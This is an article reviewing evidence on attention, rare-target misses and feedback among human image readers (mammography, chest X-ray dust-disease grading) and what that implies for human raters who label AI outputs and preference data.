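The CO-OPS trial tested a remedy for fading attention. The belief that people watching for rare events miss more of them over time dates from the Second World War. A short Royal Air Force report in 1944 found that radar operators detected fewer submarines after 30 minutes of a watch, and fewer aircraft after 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had RAF observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report each time it jumped two positions instead of one. These observers also did worse after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended a 30-minute limit for such work.

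Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. To counter it, English guidance called for breaks every 10 to 15 minutes in cervical screening laboratories, and European rules require them every 20 to 30 minutes for airport baggage screeners. But most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 studies of the effect, only four of which observed people at their real work. Two of the four were radar studies, and their results conflicted. In the airport study, screeners who could work for up to an hour and chose their own breaks detected simulated threats as often as colleagues who worked for 20 minutes.

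### Two hundred women without a break

The same researchers looked for a vigilance decrement in CO-OPS data on 1,069,566 women and 360 readers. For each of the first reader's decisions, they counted how many women's mammograms that reader had judged since the last break, defined as at least 20 minutes without entering a decision.

| Women read since the last break | Recall rate | Average time per woman |
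|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Readers became faster and recalled fewer women, but their sensitivity did not detectably fall. Despite the study's size, its estimate is not precise enough to rule out a modest loss of sensitivity, though it does rule out a large one. With every five further women, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8%, with a range from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

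The researchers think the readers' threshold for recall rose while their discrimination stayed the same. English readers start a session by recalling many women with only minimal signs, few of whom have cancer, so they can become stricter at first without missing many cancers. Breaks partly reset the threshold. The recall rate started at about 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more, and at 5% after eight hours without reading.

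Both readers recalled fewer women as they went through a batch, even though the trial reversed the order for one of them, so that the women one reader saw last were the ones the other saw first. This helped to rule out differences between the women early and late in a batch as the cause. The same decline appeared when the researchers compared only sessions of a given minimum length, which makes it less likely that the cause was readers who chose long sessions being faster and stricter to begin with.

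The result is limited because readers chose when to stop. Tired readers could take a break, so the data for later positions come mostly from readers who felt able to continue. The researchers recommend letting readers work through up to 200 women's mammograms if they wish, which is different from requiring them to.

Reversing the reading order had no detectable benefit for the women screened. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, reported that the programme found cancer in 0.88% of women when the readers went in opposite orders and 0.87% when they went in the same order. The upper limit of the confidence interval was four extra cancers detected per 10,000 women, fewer than the five the researchers had hoped for. Recall rates were 4.14% with opposite orders and 4.17% with the same order.

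Two readers disagreed about as often when they read a batch in opposite orders (3.43% of women) as when they read it in the same order (3.48%). If readers recall more women early in a batch, opposite orders should have led to more disagreement. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the extra women recalled early differ from reader to reader, so reading in the same order does not make two readers recall the same ones.

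*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway and did find a small loss of detected cancers. Between the 10th and the 150th woman in a session, detected cancers fell from 4.0 to 3.7 per 1,000 readings, and false positives fell from 5.4% to 4.3%. Sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 85.9%, while specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. These figures give a d′ of 2.8 at both points, so a higher threshold for flagging cancer could alone explain the drop in detections.

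The Norwegian loss may be partly an artefact. Staff sometimes pointed out suspicious cases so that radiologists could read them first, and the rate of detected cancers was nearly twice as high in the first three women in a session as in those after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues left the first three out of their main analysis, but if obvious cancers tended to come early, the later ones would still have been harder to detect. The study also counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, and left out interval cancers. Even if the loss is real, the fall by the 200th woman (from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000) is compatible with the English data, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

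### Missing what rarely appears

A reader who has just cleared a hundred healthy women may expect the next one to be healthy too. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarizes a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which volunteers searched for a target on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

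People searching for rare targets tend to stop looking sooner and want more evidence before they report one. Telling them to search more thoroughly is unlikely to be enough. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list remedies that failed to remove the effect, including making people wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the display they had not looked at.

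In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested the effect on mammograms. Over nine months, they slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without, all under fictitious names, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of cancers in the workload only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours, knowing it was an experiment.

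The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the experiment. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the experiment. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the experiment, a difference that could be due to chance. If only the readers' threshold for calling a mammogram abnormal had changed, the false positive rates should have differed more. The rates give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the experiment, but with so few cases, that difference could also be due to chance.

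The two conditions differed in setting as well as in the frequency of cancer. Readers may behave differently when they know they are in a study and no patient depends on their answer, which radiologists call the laboratory effect. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had once judged in the clinic. On average, they had done better in the clinic and had differed less from one another. This makes it less likely that the laboratory setting explains why Evans and colleagues' readers missed fewer cancers in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues considered a cleaner comparison within the clinic impossible, since radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

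The prevalence effect does not appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which neither experts nor novices missed lesions more often when the lesions were rare, possibly because the task was easy.

Feedback also affects how strictly people judge images. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, volunteers became stricter when targets were rare and they were told after each answer whether they were right. Without feedback they did not, and if anything became slightly more lenient. The habits formed with feedback carried over into the next set of images. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe a possible reason in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Feedback repeatedly confirms that "nothing there" was the right answer. Without it, people who keep finding nothing may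 begin to doubt their idea of what they are looking for and count milder cases.

### Adding known targets

Airport screening software inserts images of guns or explosives into the X-rays of passengers' bags, notifies the screener immediately afterwards that the image was a test, and keeps a monthly score. Evans and colleagues suggest a similar audit for mammography.

Adding known targets may also help people find real ones. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, and a tenth of the displays contained a T. The students found more of these real targets when the session also included 50 displays with known targets and feedback, with almost no extra false alarms. When the students had to look for either a T or an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the known targets, so using only guns as known targets may do little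 to help people find explosives.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that these inserted cases did not improve sensitivity over double reading in a simulated screening task, so it is unclear whether they can replace a second reader.

### Rare cases in data labelling

The closest test in AI labelling is *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026). Participants labelled blood cells rather than AI outputs, and two of the researchers work at a company that sells medical data labelling. In the first part, students looked for cancerous cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more.

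Majority voting helps only when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. If raters independently catch a violation 40% of the time, a majority of three catches it 35% of the time and a majority of seven catches it 29% of the time. Acting whenever at least one of the three flags it would catch 78% of violations but cause more false alarms.

In the second part, 290 people competed for prizes on a commercial labelling app. They received feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers, and the researchers set the share of cancerous cells in these images at either 20% or 50%. The other images were unlabelled, and 20% of their cells were cancerous. When half the cells in the feedback images were cancerous, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms.

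The researchers also asked some participants for a probability instead of a yes or no, and used the images with known answers to correct the results:

log-odds of the corrected probability = α × log-odds of the stated probability + β

Here α stretches or shrinks people's confidence and β shifts it up or down. When 20% of the known images were cancerous, pooled yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Correcting each person's probabilities before pooling raised the miss rate to about 55%, but correcting the pooled result as well lowered it to about 9%, with false alarms near 3%. An image classifier trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24%, so it learned most of the labellers' bias.

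Evidence on order and fatigue in labelling is thinner. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found in three datasets that an item's label depended partly on the items just before it. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports signs of fatigue after an hour. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the average length of three people's runs of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9 over seven batches, and agreement fell most steeply in the late batches. Longer runs alone are weak evidence of inattention, because runs also lengthen when one label is more common. With labels in random order, runs average 1.5 if three labels are equally common, but 1.8 if one label makes up 60% of the items and the others 20% each.

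### Checking oversight raters for drift

None of these studies tested oversight labels, so what follows is an inference. Rare violations could lead raters to flag too little or too much, depending partly on the feedback they get. A team therefore needs to measure the drift in its own raters.

The simplest precaution is to give each rater the items in a different random order. The English trial gives no reason to expect that this would catch more violations, but it prevents the same items from always coming late and lets a team separate changes in the raters from differences between the items. The team can then compare each rater's early and late flagging rates, and include some hidden repeats. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) made both checks with two people who labelled phrases in research papers. On 80 hidden repeats, one person kept the same label 61 times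 and the other 67 times. Among papers from 2026, the second person's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days. A check within single sessions would have missed this rise because the rate was steady within each batch.

The team can't tell from a change in the flagging rate whether a rater is missing more violations. To find out, it needs to hide known violations, similar to the real ones, among ordinary outputs. It would need about 64 per rater to estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 percentage points. Adding all 64 to 1,000 outputs of which 1% are violations would raise the share of violations to 7%, which might make the rater more alert than usual. Spreading them over about 6,300 such outputs would raise it only to 2%.

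The team also has to remove the inserted items before it calculates how common violations are or how often flags are correct. For a rater with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, raising the share of outputs that are violations from 1% to 7% raises the share of flags that are correct from 14% to 55%. Removing the items from the calculation doesn't undo their effect on the rater's threshold. The team could check for that effect by comparing how often raters flag ordinary outputs in weeks with and without insertions.

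Epping and colleagues recommend using separate items to measure raters and to train them. Violations should be about as common in the measurement items as in real work, while the training items can contain many more and come with feedback.

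## Test sets with feedback for mammogram readers

Mammogram readers learn slowly from their own work because few of the women they screen have cancer, and it can take years to find out whether a decision was right. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance*, studied 83 American radiologists who had read, on average, about 3,550 mammograms of women without cancer in three years. The 58 who had seen at least ten cancers averaged only 26. A radiologist whose true detection rate is 87%, the average in this study, could easily catch anywhere from 74% to 100% of 26 cancers by chance.

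American radiologists also often leave follow-up tests to colleagues, and most clinics cannot search cancer registries for women they wrongly cleared. In England, a missed cancer may not be found until the next screen, three years later. Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024) add in *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* that audits mainly inform the screening service, so individual readers have trouble finding their own errors.

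Test sets give readers feedback sooner. Britain introduced the PERFORMS scheme (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening) in 1991, and all British screening readers must now take part. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, describe sets of 60 cases, issued twice a year, with many more cancers than ordinary screening and harder ones. Afterwards, readers can compare their answers with the pathology results and with comments from a panel of experienced radiologists.

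Australia's version, BREAST (Breastscreen Reader Assessment Strategy), began in 2011. *Radiologist Self-training* (Lewis, Borecky and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Each set has 20 cancers confirmed by biopsy and 40 normal cases confirmed by a clear follow-up two years later. The reader marks the centre of anything suspicious and rates it from 2 (benign) to 5 (cancer). A set takes about 85 minutes. The reader then gets a score and a comparison with other readers, and can review the cases with the true location of each cancer marked.

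These tests can distinguish beginners from experienced readers. In *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2016*, Chen reported that 59 new British readers found 72% of the cancers in a PERFORMS set, while 726 experienced readers found 86%. The two groups cleared similar shares of the healthy cases (86% and 84%), so the beginners were less skilled, not just more reluctant to flag a case. It is harder to show that a test ranks experienced readers correctly.

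### Test scores and real performance

Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *British Society of Breast Radiology*, matched the PERFORMS scores of 447 readers to three years of their screening records. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a reader distinguishes cases with cancer from those without. Its correlation was 0.19 with the reader's cancer detection rate and −0.06 with the recall rate. The second correlation could easily be due to chance.

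A correlation of 0.19 is real but weak. If both measures follow bell curves, a reader in the bottom tenth on the test has about a one in six chance of being in the bottom tenth for cancer detection, compared with one in ten for a reader picked at random.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *British Society of Breast Radiology Annual Scientific Meeting 2018*, compared 533 readers' positive predictive value, the share of recalled cases that turn out to be cancer, on the test and in their screening records. The correlation was 0.141 on Kendall's tau, a measure of how often two rankings agree, though they called it "strong". A tau of 0.141 means that the test and the screening records put two randomly picked readers in the same order about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The two British studies probably share many readers, so they don't independently confirm each other.

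The correlation is weak partly because a reader's detection rate over three years depends heavily on which women happened to be screened. Random variation in either the detection rate or the test score lowers the correlation, so the test probably measures skill somewhat better than 0.19 suggests. But a service that has only the test score still cannot tell much about how an individual reader performs at work.

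The make-up of the test may also matter. Miglioretti and colleagues randomly assigned their 83 radiologists to one of four sets of 109 cases, and 48 of them later read a fifth set. Across all the sets, the correlation between performance on the test and in the clinic was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, neither clearly different from zero. In the two sets with 15 cancers, more of them hard to see, the correlation for sensitivity was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.69). In the sets with 30 cancers, it was close to zero.

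It makes sense that obvious cancers do little to separate good readers from poor ones. But the researchers could not explain why having fewer cancers should help, and the groups were small. In one of the cancer-rich sets, read by 15 radiologists with enough clinical data, the correlation was −0.51, which would mean the better readers did worse on the test. Results that vary this much can't show how to design a set. But if having fewer cancers does help, that counts against the usual design, since a third of the cases in a BREAST set are cancers.

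Qenam and colleagues asked whether test scores predict how a reader's cancer detection will change. They compared the detection rates of 41 readers in New South Wales in the two years before each reader's first BREAST test set and the two years after. The median rate rose from 55.2 to 61.6 cancers per 10,000 women, narrowly missing statistical significance (p = 0.06). The researchers then grouped the readers by whether their rate had risen or fallen.

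| Median | 28 readers whose rate rose | 13 readers whose rate fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 10,000 women, before | 52.7 | 61.8 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 women, after | 62.4 | 54.8 |
| Sensitivity on the test | 92.5% | 85% |
| Specificity on the test | 66.5% | 83% |

The change in detection correlated at 0.69 with sensitivity on the test, −0.53 with specificity, and only 0.07 with the area under the ROC curve. The medians in the table give a d′ of about 1.9 for the readers whose rate rose and 2.0 for the others. The readers who went on to find more cancers therefore had a lower threshold on the test, but were no better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The study did not analyse recall rates, so they may have found the extra cancers by recalling more women.

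The rises and falls also look like regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A typical reader in this group read about 7,600 women's mammograms in two years and found about 42 cancers. With so few cancers, the difference between two such periods would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 12 per 10,000 women, which is more than the typical rise or fall in the table. Chance does not explain why the changes track test sensitivity so closely, but 41 readers are too few to rely on unless the study is repeated.

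### Does practice improve reading?

Lewis and colleagues write that regular yearly practice with BREAST can improve radiologists' performance by up to 30%. The figure appears to come from *Improvement of Cancer Detection on Mammograms via BREAST Test Sets* (Trieu, Tapia and colleagues, 2019), which followed 50 readers through three test sets. Radiologists' lesion sensitivity, the share of cancers that a reader marks in the right place, was 21 to 31% higher on later sets than on the first. These percentages are almost certainly relative, since the same study reports a gain of 79% for trainees. A rise from 60% to 78% of cancers, for example, is a relative gain of 30%.

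The claim of "up to 30%" therefore applies the top of a range for one measure, lesion sensitivity, to performance in general. Lesion sensitivity doesn't account for false alarms. The study also included only readers who came back for three sets, and they may have been the most motivated. They could have improved because they got used to the software or gained two more years of experience at work. The study had no comparison group that skipped the practice, so it can't separate these explanations from the effect of feedback.

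Geller, Bogart and colleagues (2014), in *Educational interventions to improve screening mammography interpretation*, gave 119 American radiologists a test set and then randomly assigned them to a self-paced DVD, a one-day seminar with experts, or a control group that would get the DVD later. The DVD and the seminar used the same 40 teaching cases, 18 of them cancers. After each case, the DVD showed whether the radiologist's answer was right, and marked and explained any important finding. The 102 radiologists who finished the trial took a new test, usually three to nine months after the training.

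Sensitivity for the findings that experts would have recalled rose by more than 10% on average in both trained groups. It also rose by 7% in the control group, so a study without controls would have greatly overstated the effect of the training. The control group may have learned something from the report they received on their first test.

After adjustment for the first test, the DVD group's odds of recalling such a finding improved 1.34 times as much as the control group's (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.81), with no significant change in specificity. Its recalls were also more often justified. The seminar group did not gain significantly more sensitivity than the controls, and its specificity was lower. This is fair evidence that practice with immediate feedback can modestly improve skill, but it comes from a test, and sensitivity for cancers themselves, rather than for findings that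 experts would recall, did not clearly improve.

Evidence from the clinic is weaker. Qenam and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which BREAST participants recalled fewer women and found more cancers after taking test sets, and improved relative to colleagues who had never taken one. Readers chose whether to take part, so the two groups may have differed in motivation. New equipment can also raise detection. Blanks and colleagues reported at the 2018 British meeting that English screening found 14% more cancers after switching from film to digital images. If services in New South Wales were making the same switch, it could explain part of the improvement seen after the test sets.

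Health Imaging's *Supplemental training packs potential to improve performance in reading screening mammograms* summarizes a review of many kinds of extra training. Recall rates in actual screening improved in 83% of the studies that measured them. That is encouraging, but the percentage doesn't show how large the improvements were. The training and the measures also varied too much for the reviewers to tell which kind of training works best.

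### Learning to over-call

In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, Trieu, Lewis and colleagues (2021) built a 60-case training set focused on star-shaped masses, which Vietnamese radiologists were known to miss often. Of the 22 cancers in the set, 19 were of this type. Twenty-five radiologists read the set, saw their errors immediately afterwards, and then read a second set with a wider mix of cancers.

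The radiologists found about 60% of the star-shaped masses in the second set, up from about 50% in the first. Most of the gain came from those with less than two years' experience, who went from 38% to 53%. The more experienced group went from 65% to 69%, which could be due to chance. Sensitivity for all cancers rose by 11.4% in relative terms, but specificity fell by 18.5%, the recall rate rose by 27%, and the area under the ROC curve fell by 5.4%. The study's abstract reports the gains but not these losses.

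The study had no control group, and the second set was harder, so the training may not have caused all of these changes. The researchers attributed the loss of specificity to "context bias", in which seeing many cancers makes readers more willing to recall. But both sets contained many cancers (22 of 60 and 20 of 60). By the second set, the radiologists had also seen the answers to the first and knew how common cancers had been. Their practice had focused on cancers too, since nobody had chosen the normal cases to teach them when not to recall.

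Feedback on a test set with many cancers rewards a low threshold for flagging cases, which would overwhelm a screening service with false alarms. Suppose a reader has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%. On a set with 20 cancers and 40 healthy cases, the reader flags 17 cancers and 8 healthy cases, so about two thirds of the flags are correct. Among 1,000 women in screening, of whom 8 have cancer, the same reader would flag about 7 with cancer and 198 without, so only about 3% of the flags would be correct.

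How often this happens is uncertain. Trieu, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2023), in *Look how far we have come*, accept that readers may recall more because they know it is a test. But Miglioretti and colleagues compared test readings with the original clinical readings of the same films and found higher specificity on the test (62 to 69%, against 47 to 62%). In Geller and colleagues' trial, the DVD and the seminar used the same cancer-rich cases, yet only the seminar group lost specificity relative to the controls, so the share of cancers is only part of the explanation.

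A test set can also teach readers to avoid unnecessary recalls. In October 2021, after false alarms had risen in British screening, PERFORMS offered an optional set to show readers which features do not need a recall. Chen and colleagues compared readers' results on the regular sets before and after it, using the 317 readers who took all three. The recall rate fell from 37.1% to 34.5%, and the share of cases correctly returned to screening rose from 83.3% to 88.0%. If about a third of the cases in both regular sets were cancers, fewer false alarms would account for the whole fall in recall, and the readers would not have missed more cancers.

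These readers had volunteered for the extra set, and the cases before and after it were different, so the later ones may have been easier to clear. The organisers could check this by looking at readers who took both regular sets but skipped the extra one. If those readers' scores improved as much, the extra set probably didn't cause the improvement.

### Answer keys for AI raters

Teams that label data for AI use a similar method called golden questions. They mix items with known answers into the work, then retrain raters who do badly or discard their labels. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using such items to encourage careful preference labelling as well as to measure it. But according to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), the usual checks do not apply directly to preference items, because these have no true labels and raters differ from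 one another.

The obvious substitute for an answer key is a majority vote of raters, but the result depends on who votes. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the preference labels used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a model on such labels, record no real preference, because people answer questions they have no opinion on or form a view on the spot. In their analysis of two datasets, removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A key built from consistent raters can still be wrong, since a rater who always picks the longer answer is consistent.

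Training can change how people label. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested this in a simple grid world, where the researchers knew exactly how many points each move earned. They taught some participants to judge a stretch of behaviour by the points it collected, and others by how far it fell short of the best possible play. Each group's preferences then matched the rule it had been taught more closely than a control group's did. The experiment shows that raters will learn whichever standard the trainers choose, so a higher score after training is not evidence that the answer key was right.

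Mammography offers a partial solution, though applying it to AI raters is an inference. A biopsy shows whether a woman had cancer but not whether recalling a healthy woman was reasonable, so Geller and colleagues scored readers against both the cancer outcome and the judgment of three experts on who needed a recall. *Structured evaluation of the effectiveness of an interactive tool* (Pietrosanu, Gay and colleagues, 2012) describes a training program that uses no outcome and compares a trainee's description of a lesion with an expert panel's. An AI team could likewise keep two sets of items. The first would have answers the team can verify without relying on raters, such as code that fails its tests or a good answer into which the team has inserted a factual error. The second would have a panel's verdict and its written reasons. Because the panel may be wrong, the team would treat a low score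 on the second set as a disagreement to look into.

Short quizzes are also a poor basis for dismissing raters. Suppose the pass mark is 16 out of 20. A rater who is right 85% of the time will fail about one quiz in six, and a rater who is right only 70% of the time will pass nearly one in four. If the better rater fails and then takes a new quiz after retraining that has no effect, they still have an 83% chance of passing, and the retraining will appear to have worked. A team could avoid this mistake as Geller and colleagues did, by training a random half of its raters first and testing everyone on new items. The test should count false alarms as well as misses, and include plenty of acceptable outputs that look suspicious.

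## Certified readers of chest X-rays for dust disease

A test set can be used to certify readers as well as to train them. Since 1976, the United States has used an examination to certify physicians who read chest X-rays for pneumoconiosis, the lung disease caused by inhaling coal, silica or asbestos dust. These physicians use the same grading scale, standard images and recording form, but their readings still differ widely depending on who hires them.

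### A scale with standard images

The International Labour Office (ILO) published its first guidelines for classifying these X-rays in 1950. The reader judges profusion, the density of small opacities in the lungs, by comparing the X-ray with standard images for each category from 0 (none or almost none) to 3 (the most). The reader then adds a second number for any other category they seriously considered. A grade of 0/1 means the reader chose category 0 after considering 1, and 1/0 means the reverse. The full scale has 12 steps, from 0/− to 3/+, and a grade of 1/0 or higher normally counts as consistent with pneumoconiosis. Two readers who grade an X-ray 0/1 and 1/0 disagree about whether it shows disease, but their grades show that their opinions were close.

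Readers also record large opacities, changes in the lining of the lungs and the quality of the image. OSHA (2023), the US workplace safety regulator, requires a fixed form for X-rays of asbestos workers. If a category's written definition and standard image seem to conflict, the image takes precedence. *Proficiency, Procedures, and "B" Readers' Classifications of Radiographs for Pneumoconiosis* (Attfield and Petsonk, 2004) reports that the grades correlate with dust exposure, the amount of dust in the lungs and mortality, so the scale measures something real even though readers disagree.

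A team that grades AI answers could likewise attach an example answer to each grade and let raters record a second-choice grade, which would help the team tell near-agreement from real conflict. These suggestions are inferences from radiology.

### The B Reader examination

A 1969 law required regular X-rays for American coal miners. At first, a local physician with as little as two days' training (an "A Reader") read each film, and then one of 24 experienced radiologists ("B Readers") read it again. If they disagreed, one of seven "C Readers" decided. In *Observations on the Results of Multiple Readings of Chest Films*, Felson, Morgan and colleagues (1973) found unexpected disagreement between the three groups, which they traced to poor films and to readers' inexperience with the classification. Readers with less training tended to find more disease.

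The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) commissioned an examination from Johns Hopkins University, and those who passed were called "B Readers". *The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health B Reader Certification Program* (Halldin, Hale and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that NIOSH used for decades, in which candidates classified 125 films in six hours and needed 50 out of 100 points to pass. Ten points depended on whether a candidate systematically graded higher or lower than an expert panel, and 30 on how inconsistent the differences were. A consistently strict or lenient reader could lose all ten points and still pass.

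From 1987 to 2018, an average of 40.4% of candidates passed the first examination and 82.6% passed the periodic retest. Those who failed missed about the same share of films with small opacities as those who passed (around 7%), but raised about twice as many false alarms. So they were worse at telling diseased lungs from healthy ones, not just quicker to call a film abnormal.

According to NIOSH, the current examination has 72 images and a multiple-choice part. Candidates must pass all five sections and retake the examination every five years. They can try as often as they like, but new candidates who fail must wait 90 days before trying again. Someone with a 40% chance of passing each time would have a 78% chance of passing within three attempts, so a certificate is weaker evidence of skill than the pass rate suggests.

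Certified readers have also become scarce. Their number fell from about 750 in 1993 to 165 in 2018, when their average age was 62. Halldin and colleagues suggest several likely causes, including the spread of CT scans and the decline of the industries that needed readers.

### Agreement and accuracy

Halldin, Blackley and colleagues (2017) found in *Pneumoconioses Radiographs in a Large Population of U.S. Coal Workers* that A Readers reported substantially more disease, and higher grades of it, than B Readers. Their agreement on profusion was low, with a weighted kappa (a version that gives partial credit for nearby grades) of 0.24. In another study, B Readers who judged 172 X-rays reached 0.58. Certification probably explains some of this difference, but kappa also depends on how common disease is in each set of X-rays.

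Both figures come from Moyo, Chuturgoon and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Reader Variability in the Classification of Pneumoconiosis Using the International Labour Organization*. In their own study, three occupational physicians, one of them a B Reader, independently classified X-rays of 576 small-scale gold miners in Zimbabwe. All three had at least 15 years' experience and used the ILO's 2022 standard images. These are the results for two of them, with the last column calculated from the counts:

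| Category | Reader 1 | Reader 3 | Both readers | Both, among films that either put there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 381 | 487 | 374 | 76% |
| 1 | 95 | 33 | 14 | 12% |
| 2 | 83 | 33 | 29 | 33% |
| 3 | 17 | 23 | 17 | 74% |

Agreement was worst in category 1, the lowest positive category, with kappas of 0.09 to 0.22 across the three pairs of readers. Reader 1 had a lower threshold than the others, but that only partly explains this, since Readers 2 and 3 put similar numbers of films in category 1 (29 and 33) and agreed on only eight. A middle category is also harder to agree on because readers can depart from it in either direction. But the boundary between categories 0 and 1 matters most for compensation and is where early disease would be caught.

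The Asian Intensive Reader of Pneumoconiosis program, or AIR Pneumo, trains and examines physicians in the same classification. *Asian Intensive Reader of Pneumoconiosis program* (2024) reports that between 2008 and 2020, 83.4% passed the first examination and 76.8% passed the retest. Those who failed tended to find too much disease, as they did in the United States. The examinations and candidates differ from those in the United States, so the higher first-time pass rate does not show that the training is better.

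In *Radiographic diagnosis of Pneumoconioses by AIR Pneumo-trained physicians*, Nogami, J-P and colleagues (2020) compared X-ray readings by three AIR Pneumo-trained physicians and a B Reader with CT scans of 97 Japanese construction workers. CT showed irregular opacities in nine of the men. At the usual threshold of 1/0, at least one reader found the opacities in four of these nine men, and all four readers found them in two. All four readers correctly cleared 82 of the 88 men without opacities. Nine cases are too few for a reliable estimate of sensitivity.

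Readers certified to grade dust disease can still disagree on other findings. Tanomkiat, Timsina and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an expert-annotated chest X-ray dataset to support AI validation*, had six B Readers label films for tuberculosis. Kappa was 0.67 on whether a film was consistent with the disease but 0.17 on miliary nodules, tiny spots scattered through the lungs. One reader reported these nodules in 51% of films and another in 1.2%. The readers saw overlapping but not identical sets of films, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

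### Readers hired by lawyers

In American lawsuits over asbestos, lawyers choose and pay the B Readers who support their case. In 2004 Joseph Gitlin and colleagues at Johns Hopkins published a re-reading of 492 films that plaintiffs' lawyers had used as evidence. According to AuntMinnie's *Study sounds alarm over integrity of expert readers' testimony*, the lawyers' readers had found abnormal lung tissue in 95.9% of the films, while six independent B Readers found it in 4.5% of their 2,952 readings. PropertyCasualty360's *Asbestos Expert Testimony Doubted* (2004) reports the researchers' argument that ordinary disagreement between readers could not explain so large a difference.

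AuntMinnie's *Part I*, a longer account of the dispute, notes that a lawyer who defended companies against asbestos claims helped start the study. One B Reader objected that the six independent readers disagreed widely about the quality of the films. He also wanted to know whether they over-read in their own paid work. Attfield and Petsonk mention that letters to the journal criticised the study's design and conclusions.

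A more serious problem is that the researchers collected films that the first readers had already called positive, so the 95.9% figure does not show how often those readers find disease. One plaintiffs' lawyer said that his firm's readers found asbestos damage in only about 15% of cases.

The share of positive readings that a second reader confirms is a more useful measure. In Zimbabwe, Reader 3 confirmed 82 of Reader 1's 195 positive films, or 42%, although no other pair had a lower kappa. The rate in the asbestos study was far lower, at 4.5%. If disease was rare among the people in that study, that could explain part of the gap, because most positive readings would then be honest mistakes that a second reader might not repeat. If both readers have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% and err independently, the second will confirm 39% of positives when 5% of the people have the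 disease, but only 15% when 1% do. To separate honest error from bias, the researchers would have needed the films that the first readers had called negative.

### Readers hired by coal companies

Coal companies had the opposite interest. The Center for Public Integrity's *Johns Hopkins medical unit rarely finds black lung, helping coal industry defeat* (2013) describes Steve Day, who mined coal for more than 33 years. More than half a dozen doctors saw the most severe form of black lung, or coal miners' pneumoconiosis, in images of his chest, but he lost his claim for federal benefits in 2011.

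In *Association between Financial Conflicts of Interest and International Labor Office Classifications*, Friedman, De and colleagues examined 63,780 readings that 264 B Readers submitted to the federal black lung programme from 2000 to 2013. They used court records to establish who usually hired each reader. The table covers readers with one main client.

| Main client | Readers | No pneumoconiosis | Small opacities only | Large opacities |
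|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56 | 92.6% | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| US Labor Department | 106 | 58.5% | 37.4% | 4.1% |
| Miner | 47 | 24.8% | 67.2% | 8.0% |

Some of these disagreements were extreme. In 2,210 readings, one B Reader saw no pneumoconiosis on a film where another saw large opacities, which by law entitle a miner to a presumption of total disability.

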